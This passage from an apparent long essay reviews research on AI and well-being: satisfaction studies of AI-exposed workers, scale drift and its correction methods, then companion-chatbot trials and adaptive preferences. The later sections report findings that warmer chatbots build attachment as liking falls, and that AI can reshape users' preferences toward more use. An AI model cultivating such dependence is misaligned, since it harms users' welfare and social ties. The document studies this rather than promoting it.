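Nobody has an equally simple measure of effort for work with AI, and people's accounts conflict. Some developers in METR's study said that AI made their work easier even though it slowed them down, while Willison finds that he gets more done with it but that it wears him out. Researchers could ask diarists to rate how tiring each hour was compared with a chore that AI has not changed, such as washing dishes by hand.

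## Life-satisfaction answers that may change their meaning

Researchers can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, all things considered, on a scale from 0 to 10, instead of asking them to rate single hours. If AI has made people better off, one might expect their answers to rise. The German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP) has surveyed the same households every year since 1984, so researchers can compare people's answers before and after AI reached their jobs.

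### Satisfaction in jobs exposed to AI

In a 2025 study, the economists Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella examined AI's effect on workers' satisfaction, using answers to the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP) from 2000 to 2020. SOEP has no yearly record of who used AI, so they sorted occupations by how much AI could affect them. They compared how satisfaction changed in more and less exposed occupations after 2015, when more German firms began to adopt AI, and checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before then. According to The Debrief's *The worst-case scenarios are not inevitable* (2025), they found no significant harm to job satisfaction, mental health or life satisfaction. But when they used workers' own reports of how much they dealt with AI, they found small falls in satisfaction with life and work.

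A score for the whole occupation is the same for an accountant who uses AI all day and one who refuses to use it, which pulls any estimated effect toward zero. Workers' own reports are specific to each person, but someone who is unhappy at work may be quicker to notice AI there and to resent it.

An earlier draft of the same study, IZA's *How exposure to artificial intelligence affects worker well-being* (2023), had more negative findings. It reports that exposed workers had become less satisfied with their lives and jobs since 2015 and more worried about job security, although their mental health had not changed. Both versions used the same panel, so the difference probably comes from the method.

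Duran-Vanegas and Tuda (2025), in *The Impact of AI Exposure on Labour Market Outcomes and Well-Being*, copied the German design with a panel of Australians from 2001 to 2022. Relative to the trend in other occupations, people in occupations exposed to AI worked about 3.4% fewer hours after 2016 and earned 2.7% more per hour. Yet they became less satisfied with their hours, by 0.06 standard deviations, and with their job security, by 0.03. These changes are small. On the panel's question about the job overall, 0.06 standard deviations would be a tenth of a point out of 10. The 2025 version also reported lower satisfaction with the job overall, but the abstract of the February 2026 version, *The Impact of AI Exposure on Labor Market Outcomes and Worker Well-Being*, no longer mentions this, so the average effect is probably close to zero.

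Other recent studies compare different people at one time, and their results are mixed. Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, analysed a 2023 survey of 5,742 Finnish wage earners, of whom 9% used AI in their own work. These AI users scored 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale of job satisfaction than people in workplaces without AI. After Bryson and colleagues allowed for occupation, education, health and similar differences, the gap shrank to 0.05 points, which could have been chance. AI users did feel more engaged in their work. In a 2026 American survey, *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, people who used AI for more tasks were slightly more satisfied with life. In *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, those more exposed to AI were slightly less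 satisfied.

Workers are much more positive when interviewers ask them what AI has changed. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Nakavachara, 2025) uses surveys that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran in seven countries in early 2022. The respondents worked in manufacturing or finance, at companies that had adopted AI. About 59% said that AI had improved how much workers enjoyed their jobs, and users of AI were 21 percentage points more likely to say so than non-users. The comparison is imperfect, because non-users had to answer for their colleagues. Still, it is unclear why AI hardly seems to matter when people report their satisfaction year by year, yet most say things have got better when they report the change directly.

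### The Easterlin paradox

Economists faced the same puzzle long before AI. In 1974 Richard Easterlin reported that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness does not rise over the long run as the country gets richer. Some economists dispute this finding, known as the Easterlin paradox, and it does not seem to hold everywhere, but it describes most rich countries fairly well.

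In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) put together the longest American series of life-satisfaction answers so far. Interviewers asked people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life (0) to the best possible life (10). From 1959 to 2005 the average stayed between 6.4 and 7.1 with no clear trend. It was higher from 2006 to 2008, but those answers came from a different survey. National income per person almost tripled between 1959 and 2008.

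The interviewers also asked where people had stood five years earlier. In every survey, the average rating for the past was lower than for the present, with a mean gap of 0.74 points. Americans kept reporting that their lives had improved, but their current ratings did not rise.

There are three main explanations. Easterlin favoured real adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill, in which aspirations rise as fast as incomes. The second is comparison with others. If satisfaction depends on having more than the neighbours, raising everyone's income makes no one more satisfied. The third is scale drift, in which people feel better but expect more before they call their life a 7.

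Prati and Senik write the difference between adaptation and scale drift in two short formulas. Let c be a person's circumstances, r her reference point, h the satisfaction she feels, and f the rule by which she turns a feeling into a number:

adaptation: answer = f(h(c, r))

scale drift: answer = f(h(c), r)

A higher reference point changes what she feels in the upper line, but only the number she gives in the lower line. Comparison with others fits the upper line if r is what the neighbours have.

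Scale drift is natural if people divide a scale by what they think is possible. In a 1988 experiment that Prati and Senik describe, people matched ages to labels from "young" to "old" by splitting the lifespan of the time into equal parts of about fifteen years. If people lived to 120, the same rule would make a man of 70 middle-aged, though nothing about him had changed. The best possible life has also become longer and richer since 1959, so a 7 on the ladder may now stand for a better life than it used to.

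### What the flat German line could mean

The flat result from Germany could mean that AI had little effect on workers before 2020, which is plausible, since ChatGPT did not exist and few people in exposed occupations can have used AI much. Or AI may have helped some workers and harmed others by similar amounts. Neither explanation involves a change in how workers judge their lives. But the result could also be flat because exposed workers got used to a benefit or a harm, or because they now mean something different by the same number.

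Comparing occupations protects the result against some shifts in standards. If better phones and medicine raised everyone's idea of a good life between 2015 and 2020, and all workers rated their lives half a point lower as a result, subtracting the change among unexposed workers from the change among exposed workers would remove the half point. This doesn't work if AI itself changes exposed workers' standards. If AI made them feel 0.3 points better but also made them judge their lives 0.3 points more strictly, Giuntella and colleagues would have found no effect. A loss would be hidden in the same way if workers whose jobs had become duller stopped expecting jobs to be interesting.

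### Lottery winners then and now

Lotteries let economists test whether a lasting improvement in a person's circumstances leads to a lasting rise in how satisfied she says she is with her life. In the most famous study, from 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 winners of large prizes in Illinois. The winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average on a scale from 0 to 5, and a comparison group rated theirs at 3.82, a difference that could easily have been chance. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday things like eating breakfast or talking with a friend. Readers took these results as proof that people get used to anything.

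Brickman and colleagues studied 22 lottery winners, too few to rule out a substantial gain in happiness, and did not measure how happy the winners were before they won. Their paper is also cited for the idea that accident victims recover their happiness, which Prati and Senik call a misquotation. The paper says the victims "rated themselves significantly less happy in general than controls".

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, ran a far stronger version of the study in Sweden. They surveyed a large sample of lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw, compared winners of large prizes with matched players, and fixed their analysis in advance. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, above all with their finances, and the difference lasted more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness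 and on an index of mental health were significantly smaller. That index drew on questions about anxiety, concentration and sleep, according to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*.

So people do not fully adapt to money, or at least do not report that they have. But the Swedish result does not rule out the other two explanations of the Easterlin paradox. A lottery winner gets richer while her neighbours do not, so she still compares well with them decades later. Her scale may also stay the same, because her idea of the best possible life comes from what she sees around her, which her prize did not change. Under either explanation, reported satisfaction would still stay flat when a whole country gets richer. If AI resembles a lottery prize, its early users may report gains that last until everybody has it and then shrink.

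Prati and Senik describe a 2015 study of another lottery, whose prize was the right to move to New Zealand. The winners earned much more than the unsuccessful applicants and said that their position had improved since they moved, but their well-being scores were no higher. The researchers attributed this to a change in how the migrants used the answer scale. The migrants may equally have begun to compare themselves with New Zealanders.

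### Rating imaginary people

Surveys about people's lives can use anchoring vignettes as a fixed point of comparison, just as chatbot ratings used frozen models. Respondents rate the imaginary people in the vignettes on the same scale as themselves.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 to compare countries. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. The Chinese respondents reported having more, even though Mexico had just voted out its government. Everyone then rated imaginary citizens with different amounts of influence, and the Chinese respondents gave these citizens higher ratings too. When King and colleagues compared each person's answer with their own ratings of the imaginary citizens, Mexico ranked above China.

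The same method can compare one person at two dates. Suppose the baker rates her own life and two imaginary lives, once before she has a chatbot and again four years later.

| Life rated, out of 10 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, who works long hours and is in debt | 3 | 2 |
| Ben, who has steady work and free evenings | 7 | 6 |
| The baker's own life | 6 | 6 |

She rates her own life a 6 in both 2022 and 2026. But she rates Anna's and Ben's lives a point lower in 2026, although neither has changed, so her standard has become a point stricter. By her 2022 standard, she would rate her 2026 life a 7. In 2022 she placed herself three-quarters of the way from Anna to Ben, and in 2026 she places herself level with Ben.

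King and colleagues made two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that a person uses the scale in the same way for herself and for the imaginary people. It fails if she judges herself more harshly than she judges them, or if she becomes stricter only about her own life. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a description as the same situation. This assumption is less likely to hold over time. In 2022 a reader may see Ben's free evenings as a sign of a comfortable life. If chatbots then give most people free evenings, a reader in 2026 will picture a more ordinary life.

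Even with better wording, the correction could mislead. If satisfaction depends on what other people have, a real Ben with the same job and the same evenings would feel less satisfied in 2026 than in 2022, and the baker would be right to rate him lower. The correction would still add a point to her own score, wrongly counting a real change in how such lives feel as a change in how she uses the scale.

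### Questions with the same answer for everyone

Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed using *calibration questions* to avoid the problem of imagined lives. These questions are designed to have the same objective answer for every respondent, so that people who answer differently must be using the scale differently.

Here is an invented example with a scale from 0 to 100. Respondents rate how dark two grey patches are, and the true values are 20 and 80. One woman answers 30 and 60. She squeezes her answers toward the middle, and a simple line describes how she does it:

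answer = 20 + 0.5 × true value

If she also rates her life satisfaction at 60, and uses the scale in the same way, her true value is (60 − 20) ÷ 0.5 = 80. Someone who rated the patches correctly and answered 60 would be much less satisfied than she is.

A grey patch means the same thing in any year, whereas a vignette may not, but rating a patch has little to do with judging a life. Calibration questions can reveal that a person avoids the ends of every scale, or that her habits with scales in general have changed. They could not detect the drift that matters most here, because if the best possible life has improved since 2022, the baker may rate her own life more strictly while rating grey patches exactly as before. Benjamin and colleagues developed the questions to compare groups of people with each other, and Prati and Senik treat them as a complement to corrections over time.

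### Patients who look back

Medical researchers found scale drift in patients whose lives had changed abruptly. They address it with the *then-test*, which George Howard and colleagues developed in 1979. After treatment, they ask the patient how she was before it, rather than relying on what she said at the time, so that she rates both periods with the same scale in mind.

Suppose a woman rates her quality of life at 5 before treatment for a chronic illness and at 5 again a year later. Her doctor concludes the treatment failed. But when he asks her to look back and rate her life before the treatment, she says 3, because she now knows what a good day feels like.

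change from the two original answers = 5 − 5 = 0

change by the then-test = 5 − 3 = +2

change of scale = 3 − 5 = −2

Researchers have found large shifts of this kind in people with spinal cord injuries. In the study by Brickman and colleagues, accident victims rated their happiness before the accident at 4.41 out of 5, while the comparison group rated its own past happiness at 3.32. The victims may have been using a new scale, on which an ordinary life with working legs ranked near the top. Or they may have remembered the past as better than it was, which is how Brickman and colleagues interpreted the result.

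The then-test cannot tell these apart, because it assumes that patients remember their earlier state accurately. A patient who has been through a hard treatment has a reason to believe that it worked, and she may infer from that belief how bad she was before. The same applies to the programmers who told METR how much AI had sped them up. A patient's priorities may also have changed, so that after an injury she cares less about sport and more about friends. Her two ratings would then measure different things, and no rescaling could make them comparable.

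### Adding up remembered satisfaction

Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, applied the idea to life satisfaction in general. Members of a British panel said each year how satisfied they were and whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year before. If someone gives a lower number than last year but says she is more satisfied, she is probably using the scale differently. Kaiser found that whatever changed people's satisfaction usually changed their use of the scale in the same direction, and that unemployment and widowhood had especially strong effects on scale use.

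Prati and Senik use remembered scores instead, which lets them estimate how far the scale has moved. Their earliest American figures show how. In 1959 the average answer was 6.58. In 1964 it was 6.81, but people interviewed in 1964 placed themselves five years earlier at only 5.92. Some of that gap is bad memory. To find out how much, Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans about their lives in January 2024 and, two weeks later, asked them to recall how they had stood. Nobody's scale should move much in two weeks, yet people remembered themselves 0.12 points lower than they had said. So:

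1959 as remembered, corrected for memory = 5.92 + 0.12 = 6.04

movement of the scale = 6.58 − 6.04 = 0.54

change in satisfaction, 1959 to 1964 = 6.81 − 6.04 = 0.77

The raw answers give a rise of only 0.23. The adjusted figure is based on the assumption that the whole scale shifted upward. If instead the bottom stayed fixed and the top moved up, the scale stretched by a factor of 6.58 ÷ 6.04, or 1.09, and the 1964 average on the 1959 scale is 6.81 × 1.09, or 7.4.

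When the calculation is repeated up to 2008, the shifting version roughly doubles American satisfaction, and the stretching version raises it to 17.2 on what was originally a ten-step ladder. Prati and Senik do not believe that either increase happened. They think the truth lies between their series, which rests on the assumption that people never adapt, and the raw answers, which are comparable over time only if the scale never moves.

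The correction can also lower estimates of life satisfaction. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, raw life satisfaction in France was among the highest on record, while anxiety and depression rose by about a quarter worldwide. People interviewed that year rated 2019 higher than people had rated it at the time, and the corrected French series falls. Ukrainians gave the same average answer in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018, but on the corrected scale their satisfaction had dropped by about two points out of ten. Their average answer may have stayed the same because the war had lowered their idea of the best possible life. A survey of workers whose jobs AI had made worse could miss a loss in the same way.

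In the shifting version of the method, the change between two dates is today's answer minus today's memory of the past, plus or minus a constant. The corrected series therefore adds up people's impressions of progress, decade after decade. This is a weakness because those impressions can be badly wrong. In Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys, Americans in every decade said that morality had declined, and adding up those impressions would produce a moral collapse that reports from the time do not show. People seem to remember other people's past behaviour too kindly and their own past satisfaction too harshly.

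The correction therefore depends on the 0.12 error. That error was measured over two weeks, and Prati and Senik assume it is the same over five years. They tested this assumption by asking Britons to recall their incomes. The average error was the same after two years as after one, but an income bracket is much easier to remember accurately than a feeling. In a South African sample, the two-week error was almost four times as large. Still, the conclusion is fairly robust. Corrected satisfaction rose in the United States even when they set the error at 0.6, and removing the whole rise would take an error of about three-quarters of a point.

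The assumption that the error is the same for everyone is harder to defend. In Prati and Senik's *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), which covers more than 60,000 adults in four countries, happy people looking back overestimated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people overestimated how much theirs had got worse. In the German part, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?*, 11,056 people chose which of nine line graphs best matched their last ten years, and the researchers compared their choices with the answers these people had given each year. A worker who likes her job with AI will tend to remember her job without it as worse than it was. This may partly explain why workers in the OECD's surveys reported so much improvement. Satisfied workers in those surveys were about 18 percentage points more likely than others to say that AI had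 made work more enjoyable.

Prati and Senik checked their corrected scores against events in people's lives. Among 990 Britons, events such as a new job or a paid-off debt explained 3% of the yearly changes in raw satisfaction and 10% or 11% of the changes in the corrected scores. But someone who has just paid off a debt has a reason to say in the same interview that last year was worse, so part of that improvement would appear even if the corrected scores were no more accurate. Their tests on later decisions are more convincing. In German data from the 1980s, people whose corrected satisfaction had risen were more likely to marry in the following year, while changes in the raw answers did not predict marriage. Both measures predicted finding work after unemployment about equally well.

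### Adapted feelings or a changed scale

After four years with her chatbot, the baker still answers 6. Neither her yearly answers nor her memories can settle whether she feels better than in 2022. Suppose she says that in 2022 she must have been a 5. On the scale-drift view, she remembers how she felt and rates that feeling on today's stricter scale. On Easterlin's view, she remembers the weekends of bookkeeping and works out how she would feel about them with today's aspirations. Both views predict that her yearly answers will stay flat and that she will rate the past below the present. Prati and Senik say that nobody has yet managed to separate the two explanations.

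Asking people about their scales gives a little evidence of whether those scales have changed. When Prati and Senik asked Americans, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years before, 20% said it was lower, and 30% reported no change at either end of the scale. *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) uses long interviews about how people arrive at their answers to challenge the usual assumption that answers from different times are comparable. It seems clear that people sometimes change their scales, but not how much this explains any particular flat trend in life satisfaction.

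Counts of specific events offer the best hope of detecting a change in how people use the satisfaction scale. An interviewer can ask the baker how many nights last week she lay awake over her accounts, or how many evenings she spent with friends. A count of four nights means the same in 2022 as in 2026, though she may change what she counts as a restless night. If such counts improve while her satisfaction stays at 6, she is probably using the scale differently. If the counts of good and bad moments are also unchanged, she has more likely adapted, or the chatbot never made much difference. During the pandemic, satisfaction held steady while anxiety and depression rose, which suggested that people were using the scale differently. In Germany, exposed workers' mental health changed as little as their satisfaction did, which doesn't support the idea of a large hidden gain or loss from AI before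 2020.

Future panels could detect these shifts better by adding a few questions. Prati and Senik recommend asking people each year how satisfied they are now and, immediately afterwards, how satisfied they were a year ago. They also recommend asking about two weeks ago at least once, to measure errors of memory. SOEP asked its main panel to rate the previous year from 0 to 10 only in the 1980s. In 2022 it asked a smaller sample to rate each of the previous five years, so researchers could now check whether people in jobs exposed to AI had changed how they use the scale more than others had. Adding vignettes would also help. Vignettes and memories are unreliable for different reasons, so a drift that appeared in both would be hard to dismiss as an error in either method.

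### Whether an unfelt gain is a gain

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering, so their judgment of the baker's case depends on whether her scale has moved or she has adapted. If her scale has moved, she feels better than she did and AI has benefited her, whatever number she gives. If she has adapted, the benefit was the pleasure of the first few months, which has ended. A hedonist would also be less impressed than most readers by the Swedish lottery results, because the winners' happiness rose much less than their satisfaction.

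Others think that well-being consists in how a person judges her life, or in having things such as health, friends and free time, whether or not she savours them. On the first view, the Swedish winners did gain, because they went on judging their lives to be better. On the second, the baker's free weekends count even if she has stopped noticing them. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about losses, arguing that people who have long been poor may learn to be content with little, and that their contentment does not show they lack nothing. A pupil who never learned to write well without a chatbot, and does not mind, would be a milder case.

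The hedonist can answer that free weekends are valuable because of what people do with them. If the baker spends hers with her daughter, the pleasure can be counted, and some of it is the daughter's. If she spends them much as she used to spend her evenings, half watching television, it is fair to ask what she has gained. But the two sides disagree most sharply about a person who has adapted completely. Vignettes and memory corrections cannot settle that disagreement, because both sides agree on how she feels.

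## Companion chatbots and users whose wants change

People who talk to a chatbot for company may come to want different things, such as less time with other people, which makes it harder to judge whether the chatbot has done them good. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,026 British adults surveyed had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. Most of those people used general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT.

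Researchers usually ask such users how lonely they are. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, use a standard definition from psychology, which treats loneliness as the gap between the social contact a person wants and the contact she has:

loneliness = contact wanted − contact had

A user's loneliness can fall because she has more company or because she wants less of it, and a questionnaire score does not show which.

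### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas and colleagues paid people online to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Some talked to a chatbot, built on a version of GPT-3, that played a cheerful companion called Jessie.

| How people spent the 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Texting the chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
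| Texting the chatbot, believing it was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Texting another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing, alone | 41.2 | 46.1 |

De Freitas and colleagues found that the chatbot reduced loneliness by nearly 12 points compared with doing nothing, which made people lonelier. Its advantage over YouTube was less than 4 points, and it did no better than another person. Each group had only 32 to 58 people because the researchers excluded about half their recruits for failing a comprehension question, but the results held when they included those people.

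In another experiment, people talked to a newer version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after, and it fell after the chat on all seven days. Loneliness also fell, by about 1.4 points a day, in a control group that only answered the loneliness questions once a day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt like someone checking in. A researcher who had compared the chatbot users' last day with their first would have credited the chatbot with a fall that also happened without it.

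The control group's loneliness scores averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. After chatting, the chatbot users scored 3 to 4 points lower than that. Before chatting, their average over the week was about as high as the control group's, so little of the relief from each chat seems to have lasted until the next day. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor whom Schoenberger quotes, called the research evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

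The relief from loneliness came more from the chatbot's manner than from its abilities. De Freitas and colleagues gave the same model two sets of instructions, one for a caring companion and one for a formal assistant. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and people felt much more heard by the companion.

### Two weeks of texting a stranger

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether daily relief from loneliness accumulates. They randomly divided 296 first-semester university students into three groups. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a first-year student they did not know, another chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The students answered a loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15.

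Only the students who had texted another student were less lonely at the end. Those who had talked to Sam did no better than those who had written in the journal. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* also reports that students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. This fits the earlier experiments, since De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a chat, when some relief is likely, while Li and colleagues measured it after two weeks, when the relief would have had to accumulate.

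It is less obvious why another person did no better than a chatbot over 15 minutes but much better over two weeks. One reason may be that a stranger on a website for paid tasks disappears after the conversation, while a fellow student may become a friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students had briefly met their partners in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li also suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return a person's empathy.

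Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks a chatbot might still help more isolated people, such as the elderly. First-year students are surrounded by possible friends they could realistically text instead. For a housebound woman of 85, the realistic alternative may be closer to the 15 minutes of doing nothing.

### A month of conversations

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

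In a month-long study by Fang and colleagues, participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose month was going badly may have talked more because of it. Participants assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, and this evidence is firmer because the researchers chose who got which topics.

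A more recent experiment, also lasting a month, did have a control group. According to Fortune (2026), people who typed personal stories to a chatbot enjoyed their sessions more than the control group did, but became lonelier and less satisfied with life by comparison. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family than the control group. Louis Fréget, one of the three researchers, suspects that some AI conversations prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. The result is consistent with the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

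### Liking it less and missing it more

To study how feelings about a chatbot change with repeated use, Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial in which the 2,026 adults they had surveyed talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. They made five versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using a steering vector, a set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations. Adding it made the model warmer and more eager for a relationship, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. Each participant kept the same version throughout the trial.

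After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. Moderately warm versions were the most popular, and the warmest put some people off. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions lost 0.17 points a session and the cold ones gained 0.19. People did not rate the warm versions as more helpful at any stage. Since the versions stayed the same, the change in ratings looks like reference drift, as on Chatbot Arena, but here users also grew fonder of the cold versions, which they had found dull at first.

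Attachment, by contrast, grew. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and this sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, with faster growth for warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, compared with 28% in a separate study where people had talked to it only once. The warm versions also left people about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future than the cold versions did.

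Ratings after each session would have shown the warm chatbots getting worse, while people would probably have asked for more money to give them up. Users' sadness at parting with the chatbots may count towards their welfare or may only be a bias, and the same question arises for anyone who has grown used to a tool.

Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern using a distinction between liking something and wanting it, which comes from addiction research. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness at parting rose. They estimate that one more person followed this pattern for every 20 given a warm version instead of a cold one. Some people would fall into this group by chance, since participants reported their sadness only once a week. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that falling excitement and growing attachment are also normal in a good marriage. But spouses usually come to feel better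 understood, whereas in this trial that feeling declined by 1.7 points a week.

After a month, people who used warm versions showed no detectable benefit over people who used cold versions in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). Warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded.

The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss personal matters and half to discuss British politics. The personal group ended with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, by 0.09 standard deviations. But it did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, whereas the politics group did better than them by 0.16. Discussing personal matters with a chatbot for a month therefore looks slightly harmful compared with discussing politics for a month,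 and neutral compared with having no further conversations. The comparison with politics is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to the two topics.

### A year on Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be doing so a year later. People who used them more at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being.

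The links between chatbot use and well-being are weak. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. Indirectly, through continued use, each standard deviation of extra use was associated with well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. Zhang and colleagues favor the explanation that chatbots displace human company and so lower well-being, but they measured use, time with others and well-being in the same second survey. The data would look much the same if a user had lost touch with her friends that year, become unhappy and turned to the chatbot for company. The study also did not assign people to use Character.AI, and everyone in the panel had used it.

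The study also lost 63% of its sample between the two surveys, mostly because many participants had left the recruitment website. This makes the fall in average life satisfaction, from 4.99 out of 7 to 4.41, hard to interpret. The first average covers all 1,182 participants, but the second covers only the 439 who returned. Those who returned had lower well-being to begin with, so some of the fall would have appeared even if no one's life had changed.

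Zhang and colleagues therefore used each person's first answers to estimate her chance of returning, then adjusted for it, a method called a Heckman correction. The correction cannot fully account for things the first survey did not record. If people who had found a partner were less likely to come back, the panel would miss some of the users who were doing best.

### Which comparison to use

| Chatbot use compared with | Result |
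|---|---|
| The minutes before the chat | Less lonely (De Freitas) |
| A one-sentence journal, over two weeks | No difference in loneliness (Li) |
| Texting a fellow student, over two weeks | The student helped and the chatbot did not (Li) |
| A colder chatbot, over four weeks | No difference in emotional or social health (Kirk) |
| A control group, over a month | Lonelier and less satisfied (Fréget and others) |
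| Lighter use, allowing for well-being a year earlier | Slightly lower well-being (Zhang) |

The most useful way to judge a companion chatbot's effect on a person is to compare using it with what she would otherwise do with the time, but that alternative can change as she uses the chatbot. Suppose a woman used to phone her sister most evenings and now talks to a companion chatbot instead. After three years, the sister has stopped expecting calls. If a researcher then takes the chatbot away for a week, the woman will be very lonely, and the chatbot will appear to have been protecting her from loneliness that it partly caused. This comparison drift would make companion chatbots look more beneficial as their users' other relationships weakened.

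A companion chatbot may be a real gain for a lonely person who has nobody to phone, though it could make her less likely to look for company later.

### Wanting less

A user can also become less lonely because she no longer wants as much human contact. Philosophers call wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances *adaptive preferences*. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed them in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) defines the process as an unconscious change in our preferences in light of the options we have.

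Elster's complaint was that such preferences are not autonomous. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach, not because it had thought about them and changed its mind. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also worry about poor people who learn to be content, but their concern is more about what people lack. Nussbaum would ask what a person is able to do and be, including whether she can have friendships, and not only whether she is satisfied.

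These objections can lead to different verdicts on the same user. A man might try clubs and dating, think about it for a long time, and decide that he prefers spending his evenings with a chatbot. Elster would have little objection, because the man knew his options and chose. Nussbaum would want to know whether he could still make friends if he wished. If he had lost the confidence, she would have reason to worry even though he chose freely.

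There is some evidence that people's wants change. Among the 331 members of the Character.AI panel who were still using chatbots a year later, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. The UK trial is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to a warm chatbot, and those people ended up wanting more AI companionship. But neither study shows that users came to want human company less. In the trial by Li and colleagues, the students who had been texting a person were the most likely to carry on after the study, which is a small counterexample to the worry that chatbots reduce people's desire for human company.

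A chatbot also differs from the fable's grapes because a company sells it. If using it makes people want more of it, sales will rise whether or not they are better off. Ruan (2026) argues more generally in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that people's choices are unreliable evidence of their welfare when AI can satisfy wants it helped to create.

### The charge of paternalism

One objection to discounting adaptive preferences is that someone else is then deciding what is good for people who say they are content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule or action is paternalistic when its only justification is that it benefits the person affected, who would prefer not to be treated that way. A law that limited lonely adults to an hour a day with a companion chatbot, against their wishes and purely for their own good, would be paternalistic in this sense.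 The free-market Institute of Economic Affairs makes this charge against Sen's view in the title of its article, *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*.

*Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* explains that some philosophers respond to adaptation by counting only desires that meet stricter conditions. Stricter conditions make it easier to justify overriding what people actually want. Almost nobody's desires are perfectly informed, so an official with a strict enough test could dismiss almost anyone's.

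The objection is strong against restricting people but weaker against measuring their lives differently. A researcher who records how often chatbot users see friends, as well as how satisfied they are, does not restrict anyone. Her figures could later support a restriction, but imposing one is a separate decision. People also scale back their wants for good reasons. A runner with a bad knee who learns to love swimming has adapted to his options, but few people would say his enjoyment should not count.

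### Earlier, current and later preferences

Designers of AI systems meet this problem directly, because they have to choose what a system should aim for. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual methods assume a person's preferences stay the same. They replace that assumption with a model in which preferences can change over time and the AI's own actions can change them. Let R(x, θ) be the rating that a person with preferences θ (theta) gives to an experience x. A life that runs from period 1 to period T then has at least three possible scores:

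by earlier preferences = sum of R(x(t), θ(1))

by current preferences = sum of R(x(t), θ(t))

by later preferences = sum of R(x(t), θ(T + 1))
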